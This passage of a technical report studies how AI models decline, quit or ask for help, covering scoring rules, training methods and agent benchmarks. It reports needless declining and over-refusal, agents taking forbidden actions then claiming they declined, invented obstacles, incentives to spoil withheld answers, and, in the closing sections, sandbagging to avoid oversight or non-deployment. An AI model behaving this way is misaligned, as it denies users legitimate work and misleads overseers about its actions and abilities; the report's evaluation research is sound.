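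The studies disagree about how large the overlap is. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* measured 0.70 to 0.79 between knowledge and safety, while Itai and colleagues measured 0.19. The two studies used different models, questions and layers of the network. All these experiments used fairly small open models, and changing internal activity directly is cruder than training. The results are a good reason to test safety after making a model decline less often, but they don't show that every such change is dangerous.

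### Training on a single example

A model's tendency to decline can change after very little training. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained three Qwen3 models for ten steps on one problem about the cost of a payphone call, with the initial price per minute left out. They told a frozen copy of each model to answer if the question was answerable and decline if it wasn't, and trained the model to imitate that copy without the instruction.

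They tested the models on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science, including 404 that had no answer. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-4B.

| Training example | Unanswerable, declined | Answerable, right | Answerable, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 90.6 | 0.0 |
| Payphone problem, price missing | 86.1 | 87.1 | 3.2 |
| Payphone problem, price included | 45.8 | 90.3 | 0.0 |
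| Another problem with missing information | 82.9 | 80.3 | 6.8 |

Restoring the missing price removed the effect, so the model had learned to respond to missing information rather than to payphones. Even before training, it often noted in its reasoning that something was missing, but it still answered in 42.7% of those cases. After training, it did so in 4.5%.

Training on the payphone problem also caused a small amount of needless declining. Qwen3-4B afterward declined about 11 of the 340 answerable questions, and its right answers fell by about 12, so most of the withheld answers would probably have been right. Training on another problem with missing information led to twice as much needless declining and a much larger loss of right answers. Li and Gu add that longer training on one example gradually makes models decline more of the hard science questions they should answer.

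Li and Gu also found that this training was almost unrelated to policy refusal inside Qwen3-4B. The model refused 98.4% of harmful requests afterwards, up from 93.8%, a difference of about three requests. This doesn't contradict Lim and colleagues, because the safety risk arises when a developer trains the model to decline less, and Li and Gu trained it to decline more.

### A diagnostic sequence

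A developer who suspects needless declining can narrow down the cause in this order:

1. Choose harmless tasks with known answers and set the error penalty. Make sure that the option to decline doesn't double as a substantive answer, as "Unknown" does in logic problems.
2. Do a forced-answer run on the declined tasks, and check whether accuracy is above the answer threshold in any confidence group.
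3. Keep the tasks the same and change only the wording. Rename or move the option to decline, remove any advice to be cautious, and vary the user's tone separately from the request. A large change in declining means that the prompt is part of the cause.
4. Keep the prompt the same and compare declining with confidence, measured in a run without the option to decline. If declining falls steadily as confidence rises, the model is probably using its confidence with the wrong threshold, and a change of prompt or an external threshold may be enough. If declining hardly depends on confidence, a habit is more likely and the model may need retraining.
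5. Repeat the tests on a version of the model from before it learned to decline, if one exists. If that version answers the same tasks correctly, look for the training step at which declining rose, and check for the collapse described earlier.
6. After any change, repeat the tests and add two others, one with unanswerable questions and one with harmful requests. The change has gone too far if the model now invents answers or complies with requests it used to refuse.

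## Tasks with many steps

So far this report has considered an agent that makes one choice, to answer or to decline. An agent that books travel or repairs software takes many steps, and it can decline at the start, stop midway or hand the rest to someone else. If it stops midway, the work already done is lost, and it may leave damage behind, such as a flight cancelled but not rebooked. Learning what a stopped agent would have achieved is also harder, because a forced-answer run can mean repeating hours of work.

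At every step, the agent should continue if doing so is worth more on average than stopping now. Effort already spent doesn't count, because it is lost either way. If someone else can take over, the earlier fallback formula gives the value of stopping.

### Stopping partway through an answer

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies this comparison to a language model's written reasoning. A right final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and stopping at any point earns a fixed reward *r*. The value of continuing, *V*, is the chance that the finished answer will be right, given the text so far. The model stops as soon as *V* falls below *r*.

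Suppose *r* is 0.75, which matches λ = 3, and a model makes 100 attempts at similar problems.

| Checkpoint | Value of continuing *V* |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 for all 100 attempts |
| Halfway | 0.9 for 50 attempts, 0.7 for the other 50 |
| Before the final answer | Of the 0.9 group, 0.95 for 40 and 0.7 for 10; of the 0.7 group, 0.9 for 30 and 0.4 for 20 |

If the model decides only at the start, it answers everything and earns 80 points on average. Under the rule, it stops 50 attempts halfway and 10 more at the last checkpoint. The 60 stopped attempts earn 45 points and the 40 answers earn 38, for a total of 83.

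However, the model would earn 87.5 points if it stopped no attempts before the last checkpoint, because 30 of the 50 weak attempts recover. Davidov and colleagues prove that, with the true *V*, the rule never does worse than answering everything or deciding from the question alone, but deciding at a later fixed point can beat it when weak attempts recover.

The argument for stopping early is that reasoning takes effort, which these rewards don't count. In the example, waiting gains 0.09 points per weak attempt, so stopping halfway is right only if the penalty for the second half's effort is larger than that. If the penalty is 0.1 points for each half, the task isn't worth starting, since even the best policy averages 0.68 points and declining at once earns 0.75. But a model that has already reached halfway with *V* = 0.9 should continue, because that is worth 0.81 after the remaining penalty.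 Davidov and colleagues suggest letting *r* vary so that a model finishes questions it has nearly solved. Deducting points for the remaining effort would have a similar effect.

To estimate *V*, the researchers trained a small probe on the model's internal state at every position in completed answers labelled right or wrong. They tested it on GSM8K and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The table shows selective accuracy on OlympiadBench when each method stopped 90% of attempts.

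| Model | Accuracy without stopping | Best method that decides at one fixed point | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

On GSM8K, the models already got 87% and 88% of problems right. Selective accuracy reached 92% when 10% of attempts were stopped and 99% when 90% were stopped.

Out of 100 OlympiadBench problems, Qwen would give about nine right answers and one wrong one, and stop on the other 90. About 34 of those 90 attempts (38%) would have been right. That is below the 75% threshold at λ = 3, so stopping them as a group was justified. Phi-3's 64% is also below the threshold, so it would have done better to stop every attempt.

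On average, the rule stopped attempts in the first half of the reasoning. When it stopped 10% of attempts, it saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as deciding from the question alone, and when it stopped 90%, it saved 92% to 95% as many. The comparisons covered only decisions made before the answer or at one early position, so they don't show how much accuracy a developer would gain by checking finished answers instead.

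### When the agent can't judge its chances midway

The rule needs a good estimate of *V* before the end, which some tasks may not allow. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models search the web for answers to hard questions and state their confidence at every step. At the end, this confidence separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on word probabilities exceeded 0.60. Stated confidence at the halfway point averaged 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

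Li and colleagues attribute this to the agent changing direction. On the BrowseComp questions, it did so at least once in 87% of runs and 8.5 times per run on average, so halfway confidence often described a line of search that the agent later dropped. Halfway confidence was more informative on command-line tasks (AUROC 0.66 to 0.78), where early actions change files and limit what the agent can do later.

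A probe may detect signs of failure that the agent's stated confidence doesn't reflect. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted failure in a crafting game and a simulated shop from small models' internal states after the first round of interaction. Nobody has shown that this works for long web searches. Until someone does, a developer of search agents should probably let a run finish and then decide whether to show the answer or start again. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, restarting after a low final confidence was more accurate than making the agent reconsider midway, for a similar number of steps.

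### Learning what a stopped run would have achieved

If a separate program decides when to stop, the evaluator can let the agent finish, record the run, and check afterwards where the program would have stopped it. The evaluator can then test many stopping rules on one set of finished runs. *BAGEN* (2026) reports that a simple rule, which stops a run when the model predicts that the task is infeasible, saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

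This doesn't work when the agent quits, because the record ends there. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead compared each run that ended early with runs of the same model on the same task that were still working and had scores within 5 points out of 100 at that moment. By the deadline, the runs that continued had gained another 4.8 points on one set of research-engineering tasks and 7.2 on a set of software tasks.

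The agents that quit may have run out of ideas without their scores showing it. However, the gain was still at least 4.7 points on the research tasks when the runs were also matched on recent progress. Whether quitting was needless also depends on whether the gain justified the extra hours. Zheng and colleagues found that agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whatever their score, which suggests that they weren't weighing the likely gain against the extra time.

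Training can use an estimate that takes less compute. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), a program stops a run when it can predict the outcome with high confidence, and uses the prediction as the reward. One setting forces 4 runs in each group of 16 to finish. Like the lottery for compulsory answers described earlier, this provides some true outcomes to check the predictions against.

### AWA-RL

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, train agents that search Wikipedia several times before answering. In their method, AWA-RL, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and declining earns 1 − *p*₀. Here *p*₀ is the estimated chance that an earlier version of the agent, which never declined, would answer that query correctly. If the agent's chance is still *p*₀, answering is better when

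*p*₀ > 1 − *p*₀, which means *p*₀ > 0.5

The base rule therefore sets the same threshold as λ = 1. In the contingent-credit formula, it is the same case as classification quality.

But a search agent's chance of being right depends on what it finds. If that chance is *p* after the search, the agent earns more on average by answering when *p* is above 1 − *p*₀. On an easy query with *p*₀ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.1, so the agent does better to guess even if its search fails and leaves it with *p* = 0.2. On a hard query with *p*₀ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so it does better to decline even if it finds evidence that raises *p* to 0.7. This is a serious flaw in a method meant to stop agents inventing answers when a search fails. A flat credit of 0.5 would keep the threshold at 0.5 in both cases.

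AWA-RL makes two adjustments to the base rule. The first replaces *p*₀ with *p*₀ raised to a power γ between 0 and 1, which Zhang and colleagues call the "courage" factor. At γ = 0.2, the probability of success at which answering and declining are worth the same falls from 0.5 to about 0.25. A penalty of about a third of a point for each error would give the same threshold.

The other adjustment corrects the credit when the agent declines too much or too little in a training batch. Suppose the estimates imply that the agent should decline 40% of a batch. If it declines 70%, it is halfway from 40% to 100%, so the credit moves halfway from its base value towards −1. A base credit of 0.5 becomes −0.25, and declining then earns less than giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. If the agent declines only 20%, it is halfway from 40% to 0%, so the credit moves halfway towards 1 and becomes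 0.75.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three sets of questions that each require several facts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of successful searches and then with rewards. The first three results columns are percentages, and the scores are per 100 questions.

| Credit for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at λ = 1/3 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 | 40.7 | 11.6 |
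| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 | 39.7 | 21.5 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8 | 14.1 | 42.1 | 39.1 | 29.7 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 | 43.6 | 25.0 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 38.3 | 40.5 | 29.9 |

With γ = 0.2, the agent made about as many errors as with a fixed credit of 0.2 and gave 4 more right answers per 100 questions. AWA-RL therefore helps when the penalty for errors is small, but at λ = 1, a fixed credit of 0.6 did as well as the best AWA-RL setting.

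Zhang and colleagues prefer γ = 0.2 because it has the highest RA-F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy and selective accuracy. This measure also has a hidden threshold, because an extra answer raises RA-F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current RA-F1. Their highest RA-F1 was 0.585, which puts the threshold at about 0.29, so the measure favours an agent that answers even when it is more likely to be wrong than right.

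AWA-RL's benefit was clearest without the example searches. In that setting, a fixed credit of only 0.05 led the agent to decline 99.9% of questions, whereas with AWA-RL at γ = 0.2 it answered 46% correctly and declined 25%. The batch correction probably kept the agent from declining nearly everything, since it reduces the credit as the agent declines more often, but the experiments don't separate its effect from that of the credit for each query. AWA-RL has to run the agent on every training query beforehand to estimate *p*₀, which takes a lot of computation when each run involves several searches.

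### Agents that may quit or ask for help

To see whether an agent stops for good reasons, an evaluator needs tasks the agent should finish as well as tasks it shouldn't. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or conflicting records, that makes it wrong to proceed with one of them. An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the sound task and explicitly declines or asks for clarification on the other, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero.

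The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the sound tasks and declined 65.4% of the others, while Opus acted correctly on 76.5% and declined 79.0%. The sound tasks mainly test whether the agent takes the required actions, so Opus may have scored lower on them partly because it declined some needlessly.

On tasks they should have declined, agents went ahead in 19.7% of runs. In another 17.8%, they did nothing harmful but failed to explain the problem. In 2.6% of runs, they took the forbidden action and then told the user they had declined. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

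Asking for help can be better than stopping. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary details removed or obscured. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about those details. With all the details supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for them, it solved 39.3%. On the programming tasks, its rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%.

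Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-32B with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward equal to the share of missing details it had uncovered. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on. With four missing details, a relevant question earns 0.3 + 0.25, so asking raises the expected reward when the chance that the question is relevant exceeds a threshold of 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. A developer should set that threshold by how much an interruption burdens the person who has to answer.

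Some evaluations can't detect needless quitting. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to quit risky or unclear tasks. Average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the 144 tasks. But all the tasks had ambiguous or incomplete instructions by design, so the results don't show how often the same prompt would make a model quit a clear, safe task.

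### Scoring partial work and reports of obstacles

A task stopped midway may be worth more or less than one never started. Let *s* be the value to the user of the situation the agent would leave if it stopped now. If finishing correctly earns 1 and failing loses λ, including any damage, the agent should continue when

*V* > (λ + *s*)/(1 + λ)

If λ = 3 and the agent has done nothing yet, *s* is 0 and the threshold is 0.75. If the agent has repaired one of two independent faults and the user can use that repair, *s* might be 0.4. The threshold rises to 0.85, because a failed attempt at the rest would put the repair at risk. If the agent has cancelled a flight without rebooking it, *s* might be −1. The threshold then falls to 0.5, because stopping would leave the user stranded. The evaluator should still subtract 1 point if the agent stops there, so that the agent has a reason to check for seats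 before it cancels.

Partial credit should depend on what the user can use, not on how many steps the agent took. For software, *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) measures progress by running tests on the unfinished code. When the agent can keep its best version, the evaluator should score that one. Zheng and colleagues found that scoring the last attempt instead lowered the result by about 8 points. The evaluator also needs to assess progress separately from the chance of finishing, because a run can contain useful work and still be unlikely to succeed. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) does this by asking a judge about each in turn.

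A report of an obstacle should earn credit only if it is true. If any report earned credit, an agent could gain by inventing obstacles. The evaluator can check reports against the log of the agent's actions, and can use paired tasks, where it knows which ones are impossible. With λ = 3, scores consistent with the basic rule would be:

| What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|
| Finishes the task correctly | 1 |
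| Correctly reports, before doing any damage, that the task can't be done | 1 |
| Declines a possible task at the start and says that it is unsure | 0 |
| Stops midway and accurately reports what it has and hasn't done | *s* |
| Says that a possible task is impossible | −3 |
| Presents failed or unfinished work as complete | −3 |
| Does damage and then claims not to have acted | −3, minus the damage |

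The second row gives full credit because the right answer to an impossible task is to report that it is impossible. A false claim that a task is impossible therefore counts as a wrong answer, but an agent's statement that it is unsure does not. An agent that stops without explanation should score less than *s*, because the user has to work out what it left undone.

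## Keeping the agent from gaining by getting worse

A scoring rule can set the right threshold for answering and still reward an agent for losing ability. To check for this, an evaluator can calculate the best average score an agent can get at each value of *p*, its chance of being right. That score should never fall as *p* rises. If it does, some agents can gain by making their answers worse.

Contingent credit pays *a* for declining when the withheld answer was right and *b* when it was wrong. Above the threshold, the agent does best to answer, and its average score, (1 + λ)*p* − λ, rises with *p*. Below the threshold it does best to decline, which earns

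*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*) = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*p*

This falls as *p* rises when *a* < *b*, so the rule passes the test only if *a* ≥ *b*. Otherwise it rewards the agent for making its withheld answers worse. The table shows the best average score per task under five rules. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Rule | λ | *a* | *b* | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.95 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
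| Flat credit | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Classification quality | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Extra reward for checking | 3 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 2.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Counterfactual score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Small credit for right withheld answers | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1 |

Under classification quality, an agent that declines every task and fails every forced answer gets the same full score as an agent that answers everything correctly. The cautious agent in the 100-task example could raise its score from 75.5% to 97.5% by deliberately making its 50 withheld answers wrong. The rule in the third row, which doubled the gain from checking an answer, is worse because it gives an agent that always fails three times the reward of a perfect one.

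Condessa and colleagues use classification quality to compare ways of rejecting one classifier's answers. This does no harm, because those answers are fixed. The problem arises when someone uses the measure to compare whole agents or to train one.

The same flaw can appear when an expert takes over declined tasks. Choe and colleagues suggest a variant for judging the model and the expert together, which credits each handover with the expert's score minus the score of the model's hidden answer. If the expert is right 90% of the time, a model with *p* = 0.6 earns an average of 0.3 per handover and a model that always fails earns 0.9, although the user gets the same expert answer in both cases. Crediting the expert's score alone would give both models 0.9 and remove the incentive to fail.

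### A small credit for right withheld answers

Flat credit passes the test but leaves the agent indifferent. An agent that declines a task earns 0 whether its chance of being right is 0.6 or zero, so even a small advantage in failing, such as saved effort, could make it prefer to fail.

That matters only if someone cares about the withheld answers. In an example from Choe and colleagues, a hospital sometimes has to rely on a program's hidden prediction because the radiologist is unsure too. Evaluators may also want to know what a model could do if it stopped declining.

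The last row of the table gives the agent a reason to keep its ability. With λ = 2.4, *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0, the threshold is

2.4 / (0.8 + 2.4) = 0.75

This is the same as under flat credit with λ = 3, because the new score equals 80% of the basic score at λ = 3, plus 0.2 points for every right answer, given or withheld. The agent gets those 0.2 points whether it answers or declines, so they can't affect that choice, but a more able agent earns more of them. The cautious agent would score 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 69.5 = 45.9. It would lose 4.4 points by spoiling its withheld answers, whereas under flat credit it would lose nothing.

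Keeping the agent from gaining by getting worse is a better reason to credit correct withheld answers than the claim that they deserve a reward. It doesn't require changing the threshold, and no flat credit can achieve it, because a flat credit gives the agent no incentive to get its withheld answers right.

The evaluator needs forced answers to award the credit, but it can reduce the number with a lottery. If it checks a random 10% of declined tasks and awards 2 points for each right answer, the average credit is still 0.2. The cautious agent then needs about 5 forced answers instead of 50, while the standard deviation of its total rises only from about 5.3 to 6.0 points. The agent must commit to declining before the draw. Otherwise it could decline the tasks it knew would be checked, because a right withheld answer there earns more than a right answer given.

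The credit also rewards answers that the user never sees. At λ = 3, model Y from the earlier comparison scored 38 and model X scored 36, but X got 73 questions right, including those it declined, and Y got 70. With *a* = 0.2 and the penalty adjusted as above, Y still leads by 44.4 to 43.4. With any *a* above 0.4, X would rank first, although Y serves this user better. An evaluator should therefore keep the credit small and report the user's score separately.

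Mozannar and Sontag's result implies that rewarding a small model for ability it doesn't use can also waste its capacity on cases that an expert will always take over.

The rule also assumes that the agent expects the forced answer to count. If it doesn't, it will treat declining as worth 0. With λ = 2.4, its threshold is 2.4/3.4, or about 0.71, so it will answer a task with *p* = 0.72 that it should decline.

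The evaluator can avoid this by leaving λ at 3 and giving each declined task a fifth of the score the withheld answer would have received, so *a* = 0.2 and *b* = −0.6. On average, declining then scores a fifth of what answering would. Answering is therefore better only when its expected score is positive, so the threshold is 0.75 whether or not the agent expects the check. However, an agent loses up to 0.6 points on a task it was right to decline, which makes the score harder to interpret.

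An agent that doesn't expect a forced answer has no reason to spoil one, even if *b* is greater than *a*. But a company that sells a model and knows the scoring formula could raise the model's classification quality by making it fail whenever someone removes the option to decline, even if the model doesn't understand the rule.

### What a training update reinforces

Training may not produce the behaviour that a rule would encourage in a reasoning agent. Che and colleagues showed that a sound rule can lead a trained model to decline everything. Conversely, a model trained under a rule that gives a reasoning agent a motive to fail may never learn to fail. A training update teaches a model to spoil its answers only if the spoiled answer is part of a response that receives the credit.

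Suppose that after each decline, the training program forces an answer and treats the decline and the answer as one response. All eight responses in a group decline, and three of the forced answers are right and five are wrong. With *a* = −1 and *b* = 1, each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.77 and each right one gets −1.29, so training makes the model worse at the task. The reward based only on the Brier score had the same defect, because the answer and the confidence report were part of one response.

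With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0, the right answers get an advantage of +1.29 and the wrong ones −0.77. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the credit, so *a* = 0.02 would give the same advantages. A flat credit gives no signal in this group. Che and colleagues point out that a model that has nearly stopped answering gets very little training on its answers, and that this training could have made more tasks worth answering. A small credit for right withheld answers might keep that learning going. The experiments described here don't test this, because the contingent rewards that Pan, Gao and Zhang and their colleagues used all favour declining when answers fail.

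If the forced answer comes from a separate run used only to set the credit for declining, training doesn't reinforce that answer. The credit then changes how often the model declines, but doesn't directly train it to fail.

TIAR, Pan and colleagues' method, has no forced answers, but a wrong attempt still raises the advantage of the declined responses in its group, because it lowers the estimate of *p* that sets their adjustment. In a group with one right answer, three wrong ones and four declined, the declined responses have a combined advantage of about 3.5. If the right answer had also been wrong, the total would have been 8.

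The failed attempt, however, gets none of the increase. TIAR adds the adjustment only to responses that decline, so the failed attempt's own advantage would have been −1 instead of +1.89. Putting the adjustment in the reward doesn't raise the failed attempt's advantage either. In the earlier worked example, doing so lowered the advantage of the wrong attempts.

A developer could reintroduce the incentive to get worse by rewarding each response with its group's total reward. Suppose six responses in a group decline and two answer, with λ = 1 and TIAR's adjustment included in the reward. The total is 4 if both answers are wrong and −4 if both are right, so training that compared totals across groups would favour wrong answers.

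AWA-RL instead bases the credit on the record of an earlier version of the agent. The current agent's answers can't change that record, so the agent can't raise its credit by failing now. This safeguard weakens if the developer keeps updating the record from newer versions and the agent or its developer can anticipate the updates.

Some evidence suggests that flat credit doesn't destroy ability. In the main experiment by Che and colleagues, the model stopped answering easy questions that it could still get right when forced. In each of the three runs, the researchers could show with 95% confidence that *p* stayed above the threshold at every check for at least 432 of the 500 questions. The result covers only a small model and short factual questions, and it is not evidence about rules with *b* greater than *a*.

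### Declining as a form of sandbagging

An agent may also have reasons to look less able that are unrelated to *a* and *b*. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, as often an attempt to avoid more oversight. The paper includes models that act more cautious or modest than they are.

Developers train models to write "I'm not sure enough to answer" when they are uncertain, as an honest model should. But a model that knows the answer can write the same sentence. Anyone reviewing the declined task then sees only an apparently humble reply, without the error that a wrong answer would give them to examine.

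*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a study in which a model learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model then scored lower than it did without that condition, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The researchers set up this motive deliberately, so the study shows that a model can respond to it, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

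*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) models an agent that takes a series of tests, which ends early if the agent's danger level passes a safety threshold. An agent that wants to continue may do better by scoring lower. No choice of *a* and *b* fixes this if the consequences of a high score outweigh the points. For example, a credit of 0.2 for withholding a correct answer does little to prevent sandbagging when a high score could stop a model's release. The evaluator has to check for this incentive in everything that depends on the score, including decisions about deployment.

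In tests of dangerous abilities, one remedy is to score refusals so that they can't lower the measured ability. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some of these tests to get an upper bound on performance, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*. If a model gets 60 tasks right and 10 wrong and refuses 30, it scores 90%, so it can't make itself look weaker by refusing.

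However, the score may greatly overstate what the model can do. The same article suggests that this adjustment probably explains the few large gains it found in those results. A forced-answer run could show where the true figure lies between 60% and 90%. The method is suitable only for measurement, because as a training reward it would give declining as much credit as a right answer.

Forced answers can sometimes expose deliberate failure, because they allow the below-chance test described earlier. A model that guesses on 50 four-option questions has about a one in 1.8 million chance of getting them all wrong. A multiple-choice test would therefore expose an agent that deliberately gave a wrong answer to every question it had declined in order to get full marks for classification quality.

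This check doesn't work on open questions, where a guess is almost never right, so failing all of them doesn't prove that a model is underperforming on purpose. Even on multiple-choice questions, the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* did not consistently avoid the right answer when told to underperform, so a score near chance doesn't prove that a model is trying.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can deliberately underperform when told to, and that its actions alone may not show whether a poor result was intentional. This doesn't establish that Astra tends to underperform without being told to. In tests described in the same card, the UK AI Security Institute found very few cases in which Astra refused to help with AI safety research, but a count of refusals would miss a model that agreed to help and then did poor work. Transformer, a news site, quotes the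 OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams as "very worried" that Astra is sandbagging on safety tasks it doesn't like. His opinion is informed, but it isn't a measurement of how often this happens.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a direct search for sandbagging in 800 randomly sampled records from tests of dangerous abilities. A grading model gave none of them more than 1 out of 10 for considering or carrying out sandbagging. If 0.4% of such records contained sandbagging, a random sample of 800 would include at least one case about 96% of the time.

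However, the grader could find only the sandbagging it recognised, and a plausible "I don't know" is the hardest form to recognise. 500 of the records also came from a version of the model without the usual safeguards, because ordinary versions tend to refuse those tasks. The search is therefore reasonable evidence that obvious sandbagging was rare in these tests, but much weaker evidence about whether the released model declines tasks it could do. Testing that would require forcing the released model to answer harmless tasks it had declined.
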